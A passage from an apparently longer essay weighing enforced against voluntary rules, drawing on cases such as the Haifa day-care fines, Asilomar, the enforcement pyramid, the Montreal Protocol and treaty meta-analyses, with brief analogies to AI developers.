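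The experiments refute the idea that only an outside authority can hold players to a promise. They are weaker evidence against enforcement in general, because the most successful groups punished cheats themselves. Many farmers and fishers also run their own systems of rules, and the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on this research notes that monitoring and enforcement work better when insiders carry them out. Outsiders can even make things worse. Ostrom describes how many developing countries nationalised their forests and waters in the 1950s and 1960s. The new laws ended the legal standing of local rules, but governments lacked the staff to enforce these laws, so in practice anyone could take what they liked.

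It is hard to know how far this applies to companies or states. The players sat facing one another, had identical resources, knew exactly how the shared market worked and saw the total after every round. Rival developers of a secret technology have few of these advantages.

### When a fine makes matters worse

A badly designed sanction can also weaken a norm that was already working. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for twenty weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., but some parents arrived late and a teacher had to stay behind. The contract with parents did not mention a penalty. After counting late arrivals for four weeks, the researchers introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres. Parents who came more than ten minutes late owed 10 shekels per child (a little under $3), at a time when a babysitter earned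 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

The six centres averaged 8 late arrivals each per week before the fine, about 16 while it was in force, and nearly 19 in the four weeks after they dropped it. At the four centres that never had a fine, the average fell slightly, from 10 to about 8.

The study offers two explanations, but its results cannot show which is right. Before the fine, parents may have limited their lateness because they did not know what would happen if they were often late, and perhaps feared that the centre would exclude their child. The small fine would then have shown them that nothing worse was coming. Alternatively, they may have seen the teacher's patience as a kindness they should not abuse, until the fine led them to see it as a service they could buy. Either could explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, since parents could not easily forget what they had learned.

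Gneezy and Rustichini do not think that fines generally backfire, and they expect that a large enough one would have worked. In *La construction d’une sanction*, Deschamps and Pénin (2014) report the opposite of their result in the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine. Late pick-ups there fell from 159 a month to 96 after the town began fining late parents at its 32 after-school centres in 2013. The town had first consulted parents and explained the trouble that lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the family's income, and the town could exclude children as a last resort. These figures compare one year with the next, so other changes may have contributed to the fall.

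The Haifa result is also less secure than its fame suggests. *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2019) reports an online survey about the same situation. In its initial results, a fine reduced how late people expected to be. Such predictions are weaker evidence than parents' actual behaviour, but six centres in one city are also weak support for a general theory.

Other settings show similar effects. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, surveyed fifty experiments and concluded that incentives often displace people's better motives, and less often strengthen them. People can take an incentive as a sign that whoever imposed it is selfish or distrustful, or that self-interest is acceptable in the situation. An incentive can also make people feel controlled, or gradually change the values they learn. In one of the paper's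 examples, the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a fifteen-day limit in December 2001. Ten times as many firefighters called in sick over Christmas and New Year as the year before, and annual sick days rose from 6,432 to 13,431. But the paper also cites former prisoners in Italy who committed fewer crimes when they faced longer sentences for reoffending.

This kind of backfiring is most likely where people already behave fairly well out of decency or uncertainty and somebody imposes a small, fixed penalty without explanation. It is less likely where the penalty clearly exceeds the gain, grows with repeated violations or is imposed by the group itself. Companies that break a rule for profit are less guided by conscience, so a penalty has less of it to displace, though their engineers and managers may be strongly guided by it. A low maximum fine is still risky for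 companies, because they then know the most they could pay for a violation. A developer that had feared losing its licence or its reputation might be relieved to learn that the maximum fine was $1 million.

### Scientists who restrained themselves

The leading case of experts holding back without any threat of punishment comes from molecular biology. In the early 1970s researchers learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what is called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried about what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off the experiments that seemed most dangerous, such as giving bacteria new kinds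 of resistance to antibiotics. No law required researchers to comply, but they appear to have done so.

In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should follow the pause. They agreed to end it and match the precautions to the danger. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. They also agreed to hold off on a few experiments, including cloning genes from the most dangerous pathogens.

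Restraint was easier than usual because few laboratories had mastered the technique, their leaders knew one another, and the pause was short. The scientists also acted partly out of self-interest. Lawyers at the meeting warned them that they could be liable for accidents, and many participants expected politicians to write the rules if scientists did not. Even so, the researchers gave up work that could have made their reputations when nobody could yet show that the danger was real, and they did so faster than a legislature was likely to act.

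The usual reply is that the voluntary period lasted just under two years. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American biomedical research, turned the Asilomar principles into detailed guidelines and made them a condition of its grants. Universities had to set up committees to review experiments, and a laboratory that broke the rules could lose the grants on which academic biologists' careers depended. When Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without the necessary approval, the agency penalised him and he lost federal funding.

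The guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money, though those companies generally said they would follow them. Congress considered several bills to cover these companies but passed none. Asilomar is good evidence that a profession can pause quickly and design sensible rules for itself. It is much weaker evidence on whether unenforced restraint would have lasted, since most of the researchers concerned soon risked losing their funding if they broke the rules.

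A later norm in the same field relied more on good faith. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit on gene editing declared that it would be irresponsible to create babies from edited embryos until the safety questions were answered and society broadly agreed. Chinese health rules from 2003 already barred fertility clinics from altering embryos' genes but did not specify a criminal penalty. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV.

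Scientists around the world condemned the experiment. Some foreign researchers had known of the plan beforehand, and a few had advised against it, but none publicly warned about it. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court found that He and two colleagues had forged ethics documents and practised medicine illegally. It sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

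The norm may have restrained many other scientists, though nobody can count the experiments that did not take place. But it had to restrain all of them to prevent what happened. If ninety-nine laboratories out of a hundred had kept to the 1974 pause, the risk would have fallen a long way, but one doctor or scientist who ignores the rule on embryos is enough to produce a child with edited genes. He Jiankui's prison sentence came too late to protect the twins, and a review that could have stopped the work failed because the documents were false. He Jiankui did not intend to hide the births for long and seems to have expected acclaim, so a clear criminal penalty might have done more to deter him than better detection.

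### What heavy enforcement can cost

Strong enforcement also does damage. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek out regulation and use it to keep competitors away, which economists call regulatory capture. He pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not admitted a new major carrier since 1938. The power that makes a regulator effective also gives companies a reason to capture it, since they gain little by influencing an agency that can do nothing.

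Governments can also use the same power for their own ends. Under an Act of 1662, nobody in England could lawfully print a book without a licence, and the printers' and booksellers' guild helped to search for illegal presses. The Act gave the government a way to suppress its critics and the guild a way to suppress its rivals, until Parliament let it lapse in 1695. Appeals to independent courts and published reasons for decisions reduce this danger, but they slow enforcement.

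Compliance often burdens small firms most, because much of its cost is the same for every firm. A $2 million audit would take 20 per cent of annual revenue from a company that earns $10 million, but only 0.02 per cent from one that earns $10 billion. Small toy makers faced this problem after Mattel recalled millions of toys in 2007, many because of lead paint, and Congress responded by requiring outside laboratories to test children's products. Makers of handmade toys protested that the tests could cost more than they earned from a product, while Mattel obtained permission to use its own laboratories. Congress eased the rules for small producers in 2011.

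The largest claim of this kind is that American regulators stifled nuclear power. Critics say that officials kept changing safety requirements while plants were under construction, so owners had to redo finished work and pay interest on their loans during the delays. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered from 1974 through 1979, and coal supplied much of the electricity instead. By standard estimates, coal kills hundreds of times as many people per unit of electricity as nuclear power does, mainly through air pollution. If regulation caused the switch, it may have caused far more deaths than it prevented.

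That condition is disputed. After the 1973 oil crisis, growth in electricity demand slowed sharply and interest rates climbed, which led utilities to cancel coal plants as well as nuclear ones. In a 2020 study of American nuclear construction costs, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" expenses such as supervising labour. They also found that the cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety regulation explained only part of that rise. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost more than $30 billion, about twice the original estimate, even though Congress had streamlined the licensing process to avoid the old delays. South Korea also licenses and inspects its reactors, yet it built a series of similar ones at falling cost.

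Regulation probably did make American reactors more expensive, though nobody has established by how much. The South Korean record suggests that shifting requirements and one-off designs did more harm than inspection. But enforcement magnifies the effect of a mistaken rule, because companies have to pay to meet a needless requirement that they could ignore if no inspector could close the plant over it.

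## The case for soft rules with sanctions in reserve

One way to limit that damage is to begin gently but keep the power to close a company's plant if it refuses to cooperate. The company then has a chance to show that a requirement is pointless before spending much on it, and the regulator can still act if the company is only stalling. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) developed this idea into an influential theory of how to combine persuasion with punishment. It draws on game theory and on Braithwaite's fieldwork, in which he interviewed executives and watched inspectors at work in coal mines and nursing homes.

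### The enforcement pyramid

The theory arranges sanctions in a pyramid. At the base, inspectors explain the rule and ask the company to fix the problem. If that fails, they send a warning letter, then impose a civil fine, then prosecute, then shut the plant temporarily or suspend its licence, and finally revoke the licence. The pyramid narrows towards the top because most cases should end near the bottom. The steps vary between industries.

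The game-theory part of the argument comes from the political scientist John Scholz, who modeled regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma between a company and its regulator. Both save time and legal fees if the company obeys in good faith and the regulator is flexible, but each can gain by exploiting the other. Scholz recommended tit-for-tat, in which the regulator cooperates until the company cheats, then punishes it, and forgives it as soon as it complies again. Under this strategy, a company that expects to deal with the same regulator for years gains little by cheating once.

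Braithwaite gave the same advice without assuming that companies care only about money. Some nursing homes made expensive improvements where the authorities never prosecuted anyone, and their managers said that the law required the improvements or that the residents needed them. Treating such managers as suspects insults them and encourages them to resist, but some people will cheat an inspector who trusts everyone, and it is hard to know in advance who. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, Braithwaite argues that a policy is more likely to be sound when opposite assumptions about human motives lead to it.

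Starting with persuasion also saves inspectors time, since a mining inspectorate that always prosecutes "will spend more time in court than in mines". Persuasion brings in information too. Braithwaite often saw mine safety managers take an inspector aside to point out a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix. They had less reason to do this when the inspector arrived looking for someone to punish. They would also have had less reason if the agency never punished anyone, because some informants talk partly to protect themselves.

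Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion will fail with a company that cares only about profit and will never meet the regulator again. Escalation also takes time. A regulator can reasonably send a warning letter about a missing guard rail in a factory, but it has to order an immediate shutdown if a reactor's cooling isn't working.

### Why persuasion needs a credible threat

Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls during the Second World War, estimated that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule and 5 per cent would try to evade it. He thought the other 75 per cent would probably obey, but only if the threat to punish the dishonest 5 per cent was credible. These figures are one official's impression, but the 75 per cent resemble a developer that will test its system only if it expects its rival to test too.

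A severe penalty may deter little if the regulator is unlikely to impose it. Suppose that losing its licence would cost a television station $100 million, but the regulator would revoke it for a minor breach only once in 10,000 cases because viewers would be so angry. The expected cost to the station is $10,000. A fine of $200,000 that the regulator imposes half the time has an expected cost of $100,000, ten times as much. An agency that can only revoke licences therefore does little to deter everyday misconduct. If an agency can only impose small fines, its penalties are credible but too weak. Ayres and Braithwaite think that American workplace safety inspectors were in this position, with petty fines that irritated employers but didn't frighten them.

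Rising penalties also remove the profit from delay. Suppose a company must install a $1 million filter and saves $100,000 in interest for each year it waits. If the inspector always drops the case once the filter is in place, waiting pays even for a company that intends to comply eventually. A fine of $150,000 for the first year, and more for each later year, makes it cheaper to comply immediately.

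Governments can apply the same approach to a whole industry. They may first let it regulate itself, then require each company to write rules that officials approve and enforce, and finally impose detailed rules with fixed penalties. This gives trade associations a reason to discipline members whose misconduct could bring stricter regulation on everyone.

The reasoning for this approach is stronger than the evidence. A study of 96 Australian regulators found a group that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them, such as the central bank, which could take over other banks. Braithwaite called them "benign big guns" and suggested that agencies with the harshest sanctions in reserve can rely most on persuasion. But the data could not show whether these agencies achieved better compliance, and an agency that had fallen under its industry's influence would also leave its powers unused. Braithwaite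 later withdrew the idea as a general theory of social action in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* (2014), because peaceful resistance movements succeed more often than armed ones, though that finding has little bearing on fines and licences.

A 2016 review of research on corporate crime by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues supports the theory more directly, and John Braithwaite's website lists it among the evidence. It found that combinations of measures worked better than single ones, but it is weaker evidence that regulators should apply them in the order of the pyramid.

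### How soft law can harden

Governments can take a similar approach with one another, starting with a loose commitment and tightening it later. In 2000, the lawyer Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal explained why governments often do this. Precise and binding agreements are hard to negotiate, because negotiators fight over every phrase when a court may later hold their governments to it. Ministers also dislike giving an outside body authority over matters they regard as their own. A softer agreement is quicker to reach, and governments that want different things can sign it without settling all their differences.

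Soft rules are also more flexible than binding ones when nobody knows what a rule will cost. A government that would refuse to bind itself may be willing to try a guideline for a few years. In the meantime, its officials gain experience, and companies that have paid to follow the guideline may want a law that makes their competitors pay too.

Rules against foreign bribery developed in roughly this way. In 1977 the United States made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials, and the companies complained that their rivals still could. American diplomats pressed other rich countries to follow. Members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on a non-binding recommendation in 1994 and a binding convention in 1997. More recently, lawmakers have begun to turn AI companies' own safety frameworks into legal duties.

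Many guidelines stay voluntary, so such cases do not show that soft law usually hardens. The prospect of hardening can also make a soft rule more difficult to agree on. Shaffer and Pollack, in *Hard v. Soft Law*, argue that hard and soft rules often work against each other, as happened with food standards. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, an international body, had long issued voluntary standards without much conflict. In 1995 the new World Trade Organization began using them as a benchmark in trade disputes. That July the commission's members split 33 to 29 over whether to approve growth hormones in beef.

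### A voluntary programme with inspectors nearby

Companies may voluntarily limit themselves in the hope of heading off stricter rules or getting easier treatment under existing ones. The 33/50 programme of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers a test of both motives. In 1991 the EPA began asking companies to reduce their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. It aimed to cut the total from its 1988 level by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995. It eventually invited 10,167 companies, and 1,294 joined. Companies were free to break their pledges, according to the magazine Resources, and the EPA said that it would not go easier on those that took part.

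Releases by participants fell by 59 per cent between 1990 and 1996, while releases by other companies fell by 43 per cent. This comparison cannot show that the programme worked, because the companies that joined may have been planning larger cuts anyway. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, tried to separate the two explanations. They followed 319 manufacturers with 1,257 facilities from 1989 to 1995, and examined which companies joined, how much each released, and how often officials inspected and penalised them. They allowed for differences such as size, industry and research spending, and corrected statistically for unobserved traits that might lead a company both to join and to pollute less.

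An enforcement action against a company in 1989 or 1990 raised its probability of joining by about 12 percentage points, in a sample where half the companies joined. By 1995, participation had reduced a facility's chance of an inspection by 26 per cent and its chance of an enforcement action by 44 per cent. Participants seem to have received gentler treatment, whatever the EPA's official position. Innes and Sam also estimate that joining cut releases by more than 45 per cent of participants' average 1990 level.

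The evidence on the threat of new regulation is less direct. Innes and Sam used membership of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, to measure how easily campaigners in each state could win stricter laws. Companies in states with more members per head were more likely to join and released less. This fits the idea that they wanted to head off regulation, but membership may also reflect pressure from neighbours or employees. Innes and Sam found no sign that companies joined to attract environmentally minded customers.

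The estimated fall in pollution is the least certain result. Between 70 and 85 per cent of it came in 1992, soon after the first companies signed up, so some may have pledged cuts that were already under way. But participants had cut their releases by only 18.5 per cent from 1988 to 1990, compared with 35.5 per cent for other companies, so they were not simply claiming credit for past cuts. Innes and Sam also report that Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna had earlier found no effect on pollution once they allowed for changes over time that affected all companies.

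A later EPA programme for metal finishers gives clearer evidence that the threat of regulation can reduce emissions. Companies inside and outside the programme both cut their emissions substantially when the agency first threatened to regulate them. This suggests that such threats cause some of the reductions credited to voluntary programmes.

### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 combined soft and hard methods on a much larger scale. It limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. Companies used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The treaty followed a 1985 convention that imposed only general duties. It began with a plan to halve the use of CFCs, and its members later agreed to end production almost entirely, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in developing ones.

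The treaty's strongest threat was against countries that stayed outside it. Members had to stop buying the chemicals from non-members, and later stop selling to them. An official memo from the Global Atmosphere Division describes an exemption for non-members that could prove they followed the treaty's controls. The ban therefore punished a country for avoiding the controls, whether or not it had signed.

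This kind of threat gets stronger as membership grows. Suppose a country that stays outside saves $10 million a year by not switching chemicals, but loses $1 million a year in trade for each member. It is $5 million better off outside when there are five members, but $5 million worse off when there are fifteen. Once more than ten countries have joined, the rest have a reason to follow, and each new member adds to the pressure. Members also lose little by carrying out the threat, because a ban on imports protects their own manufacturers. South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators, joined in 1992, and every country eventually did.

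Poorer countries objected that they would have to pay for a problem rich ones had caused. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, and the Fund has since received more than $4 billion. The members can also withhold this money, which gives them some leverage.

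A country that falls behind goes before a committee of ten members, often after reporting itself. The United Nations handbook on the treaty lists possible responses in order: help, formal cautions, and then the loss of treaty rights, such as the right to trade in the chemicals or receive funding. This is close to an enforcement pyramid, though the lowest step offers money as well as advice.

Russia was the first serious test. In 1995 it warned, along with Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine, that it might miss the coming deadline, according to *Decision VII/18* of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), which runs the treaty's secretariat. UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (1995) shows that Russia was a member of the committee that took up the case, although the rules barred countries from helping to decide their own cases. The members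 supported aid, asked for more information and limited Russia's exports of the chemicals, over Russian objections.

Russia still broke the rules in 1996. It used 12,345 tonnes of CFCs that year, weighted for damage to ozone, when it should have used close to none. But this was down 41 per cent from 20,990 tonnes in 1995, and UNEP described the progress as significant. Some of the fall probably came from the collapse of Russian industry. According to edie, an environmental news site, donors later agreed to compensate Russian producers for closing their plants, which the head of UNEP said would remove half of the world's capacity to make CFCs and related chemicals. Production stopped at the end of 2000.

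The committee forgave a later lapse, as tit-for-tat recommends. In 2009 Russia exported 70.2 tonnes of a related group of chemicals to a country that had not accepted the relevant amendments. The members took no further action because Russia had since tightened its controls, according to UNEP's *Decision XXIII/27*.

### The return of CFC-11

In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012, even though governments reported almost no production. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan recorded growing spikes of CFC-11 as polluted air passed over them, while measurements on other continents were consistent with falling emissions nearby. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) estimates that eastern China released about 7,000 tonnes a year more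 in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012. This increase accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*.

The measurements could not identify the companies responsible, but journalists and environmental investigators had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11. According to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, new production was the likely source, and the Chinese authorities closed some illegal factories. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about their level before the rise.

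The treaty's reporting system had missed the problem because it relies on figures from governments, and illegal factories don't report their output. Scientists found it by measuring the air, which no company could falsify. They were lucky to have stations downwind of eastern China. As The Conversation (2019) noted, the case exposed gaps in the monitoring network, and a similar source in a region without stations might have gone unnoticed for longer. The treaty's members never formally punished China. Chinese officials sanctioned the producers, since they had the power to close factories and, after the reports, a strong reason to use it.

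### Threat, aid or cheap substitutes?

Much of the treaty's success, especially in rich countries, came from its low cost. American officials estimated in the late 1980s that, even if no other country acted, the controls would cost the United States about $21 billion over the long term and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer. Chemical companies such as DuPont expected to sell replacements for CFCs. Electronics firms that had cleaned circuit boards with CFCs found they could use water or citrus-based solvents instead, sometimes for less money. A government that gains by acting alone needs no threat from other governments, although it may still have to enforce the rule against its own companies.

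Cheap substitutes explain less well why developing countries joined, since they had less money to invest in new equipment and more urgent problems than skin cancer. China and India held out until the Fund existed, so aid probably mattered most to them. The threat to trade probably mattered most to exporters such as South Korea. These judgements rest largely on which countries joined and when, and we can't test what would have happened without the trade ban or the Fund.

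In the CFC-11 case, the illegal trade grew up among foam makers, for whom the banned chemical was still cheaper than the legal alternatives. They used it despite twenty years of habit and near-universal membership in the treaty. So the treaty needed little enforcement where the substitute was cheap, but it took detection and factory closures to enforce it where the substitute was expensive. This is what the weak form of the enforcement thesis predicts, and it also fits the managerial school's account of the countries that wanted to comply but lacked the means.

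### Can a threat last if nobody carries it out?

Companies may stop believing in a sanction that the regulator never uses, but unpunished violations damage the threat much more than a long period without any violations. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its regulator is tough. A tough regulator would punish a flagrant violation 80 per cent of the time, and a weak one never would. If nobody commits a flagrant violation, the company learns nothing about the regulator and has no reason to change its estimate. If a competitor openly commits one and escapes punishment, the company should lower its estimate to about 17 per cent. After a second escape, the estimate should be below 4 per cent.

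Regulators with weak penalties can bluff for a time. The sociologist Keith Hawkins studied British water pollution inspectors who could expect the courts to impose only trivial fines. The inspectors talked instead about the humiliation of a trial and made prosecution sound inevitable. Ayres and Braithwaite doubt that such a bluff would last long in the United States, where companies go to court more readily. An agency can also damage its own reputation, as the chairman of Australia's broadcasting regulator may have done in 1987 by calling the agency "a toothless tiger" because of gaps in its powers.

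Ayres and Braithwaite recommend occasionally taking a defiant company to the top of the enforcement pyramid, with fair warning at each step and wide publicity. One case can influence many companies. In the United States, even plants that already discharged less pollution than the law allowed made further cuts after regulators fined other plants. But if an agency has not used its strongest power for years, its staff may no longer know how, and its lawyers may find that the power has never been tested in court. The agency should choose its first case carefully, because a defeat would confirm companies' suspicion that the threat was empty.

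## Do rules with enforcement get better results? Treaties and chemical plants

The ozone treaty and the tanker equipment rule both worked, but a few successes cannot show whether enforcement usually helps. Steven Hoffman of York University in Canada spent ten years leading a study of whether treaties achieve their aims and which features help them do so. The team used a method from medicine, where researchers pool many trials to find out whether a drug works. It published the results in 2022.

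### What fifty-three treaties achieved

The team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, Hoffman writes in an article for Democracy Without Borders. It found 224 studies that had measured the effects of treaties between more than two countries. Only 82 of them, covering 53 treaties, were good and detailed enough to combine in a single analysis.

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, but that treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average.

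The team also compared four ways of holding governments to a treaty. Transparency mechanisms require them to share information, oversight mechanisms monitor them, complaint mechanisms handle grievances against them, and enforcement mechanisms impose sanctions such as fines or expulsion from a treaty body. Outside trade and finance, treaties with enforcement mechanisms did better than those without. The other three mechanisms made no detectable difference, which is a problem for the managerial school because transparency is one of its main remedies.

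Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports how many treaties in the sample had enforcement mechanisms.

| Policy area | Treaties | With enforcement | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Intended effects |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | No measurable effect |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 | No measurable effect |

The pooled results are a poor guide to how large the effects were. The 82 studies measured things as different as trade flows and torture, so the team converted their results to a common scale, the Z-statistic. This is normally an estimate divided by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose one treaty cuts pollution by 2 per cent, with a standard error of 0.5, and another cuts it by 20 per cent, with a standard error of 10. The first scores 4 and the second only 2, although its estimated effect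 is ten times as large. Studies of trade often draw on thousands of pairs of countries, which shrinks the standard error and may have raised the scores of trade treaties.

The sample is also small. Governments have made more than 250,000 treaties, and the 53 in the analysis are the ones that researchers happened to study well. Poirier and Hoffman accept that many treaties may appear ineffective only because they have had too little rigorous study. An average can also hide individual successes. Environmental treaties as a group showed no measurable effect, yet the world has phased out more than 99 per cent of the production and use of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to the science magazine Eos.

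Most surprisingly, the team linked the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child to worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that they will face few consequences for breaking them. But every member of the United Nations except the United States has joined this convention, so researchers have almost no non-members for comparison. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* notes that findings on human rights treaties vary with the treaty and the method. An earlier analysis by Beth Simmons, for instance, found weak evidence that the convention had increased measles vaccination.

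The political scientist Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that a government's human rights score can get worse even when its behavior doesn't, because monitoring groups have become stricter and better informed over the years. If joining a treaty attracts more scrutiny, some of the harm that treaties appear to do may reflect better detection of abuses.

### A finding that rests on two treaties

Only two of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance had an enforcement mechanism, and both were environmental. The evidence that enforcement helps in these fields therefore comes from comparing two treaties with 31 others. Several studies of the same treaty add more estimates, but they cannot separate the effect of its sanctions from the effects of its other features and circumstances. If cheap substitutes had made one of the two easy to obey, the analysis would have attributed the result to enforcement.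 No human rights or security treaty in the sample had sanctions, so the advice to add them to such treaties is a guess based on the two environmental ones.

Trade and finance is the only field with a reasonable number of treaties of both kinds, nine with enforcement mechanisms and eleven without. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier says that these treaties worked with or without enforcement mechanisms.

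The team planned the comparison in advance, so it is less likely to have tried many comparisons and kept the one that worked. But its published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement, along with fines and legal penalties, while the final analysis used a narrower definition based on specific sanctions.

Governments also decide which treaties to enforce. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the U.S. Sometimes Supports International Treaty Enforcement* reports that the political scientists Skodvin and Hovi argue the United States supports international enforcement when it expects the benefits to exceed its own costs. Enforcement will look more effective than it is if governments attach sanctions mainly to treaties they already want to keep, and less effective than it is if they save sanctions for treaties they expect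 others to resist.

A sanction written into a treaty may have little effect. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its target for greenhouse gases had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 per cent. It could avoid this penalty by refusing a target for that period or by leaving the protocol. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced in 2011 that it would leave.

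### Why trade is unusual

Countries can enforce a trade treaty themselves even if it has no enforcement mechanism. If one country raises its tariff on another's steel, the injured country can raise its tariff on the first one's whisky. The injured country knows it has been harmed, it can single out the country responsible, and its own distillers will welcome the protection.

Retaliation of this kind is hard to imagine for most other treaties. No government can respond to the torture of prisoners abroad by torturing its own. It can cut off aid or trade, but then it bears the burden while every other member shares any benefit. *International Treaty Enforcement as a Public Good* examines this problem. Arms control falls in between, because a country whose rival builds forbidden missiles can build some too. The political scientist Dai notes that Downs and colleagues found that the expectation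 of punishment helped to hold some Soviet–American arms agreements together even though the texts provided for none, so it would be misleading to call those agreements "unenforced".

Trade agreements offer a way to test how much retaliation matters, because partners can threaten to withdraw market access if a country breaks a difficult promise. Many agreements now contain clauses on labour standards, the environment and civil rights, and some of these clauses are enforceable. *Pursuing Environmental and Social Objectives through Trade Agreements* (Francois, 2024) examined their effects in more than 120 countries over several decades. It compared each country that accepted a clause with a weighted mix of other countries that had followed a similar path beforehand. It found no evidence that the labour or civil rights clauses improved the outcomes they covered, and mixed evidence for the environmental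 clauses.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to strengthen weak treaties by adding sanctions. The best reply is probably that governments hardly ever use sanctions. The first labour dispute under a trade agreement to reach a ruling began with a complaint about Guatemala in 2008. The United States lost the case in 2017 because the panel was not satisfied that Guatemala's failures to enforce its labour laws had affected trade in the way the agreement required.

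### Effects that came before the law

Hoffman's team also found evidence for the other side. Studies found larger effects when they measured from when governments signed a treaty than from a later stage, such as ratification (when a country formally agrees to be bound) or the treaty's entry into force. If treaties worked mainly through legal duties and courts, one would expect the opposite.

Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiation itself changes behaviour. Officials from different countries meet repeatedly, campaigners and journalists pay attention, and governments come to share expectations about proper conduct. This process, which social scientists call socialisation, might also help explain why treaties negotiated by a few countries seemed to achieve more than those involving hundreds, though large groups also tend to weaken a text until everybody can accept it.

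*Before ratification* argues that governments change their policies early out of self-interest, to get a treaty approved abroad. For example, a country that wants a trade agreement might strengthen its patent laws to win over drug companies in the partner country, whose support the agreement needs there. The treaty has no legal force yet, but the government reforms because it could otherwise lose a valuable agreement. This explanation is closer to the enforcement school's view than to socialisation. Governments may also sign when they have already decided to reform, in which case signing causes very little of the change.

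Early effects may not last, either. One study found that governments were less likely to torture a year after signing the Convention against Torture, while another found that signing made torture more likely. Hoffman's team thought that authoritarian governments might sign for a quick political advantage, with no strong enforcement to make them comply afterwards.

Still, some treaties without sanctions seem to change conduct. A study that poliscidata summarises compared countries that joined three human rights treaties with countries that were about as likely to join but did not. The convention on discrimination against women improved women's rights, but neither the torture convention nor the covenant on civil and political rights had a notable effect. None of the three gives an international body the power to punish a government, so the absence of sanctions cannot explain why only one worked.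 A government that relies on torture to stay in power may find it easier to give women more legal rights than to give up torture.

### The chemical industry's promise

Companies are easier to compare than countries, because there are more of them and they operate under the same national laws. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the entire chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to take part.

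The programme had ten principles and more than 100 recommended management practices, but it set no limits on pollution. Companies had to work towards "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" and chose their own targets, so a company could in theory comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the report, but nobody from outside had to check it. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so.

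King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, saw three ways the programme might work without penalties. Executives with poor records might feel ashamed in front of their peers, members might come to care more about the environment, and they could teach one another cheaper ways to cut waste. But a company might also join for the reputation and then do little, since outsiders would find it harder to tell careful members from careless ones.

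To find out which happened, King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Federal law required plants above a certain size to report their releases of toxic chemicals. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that level.

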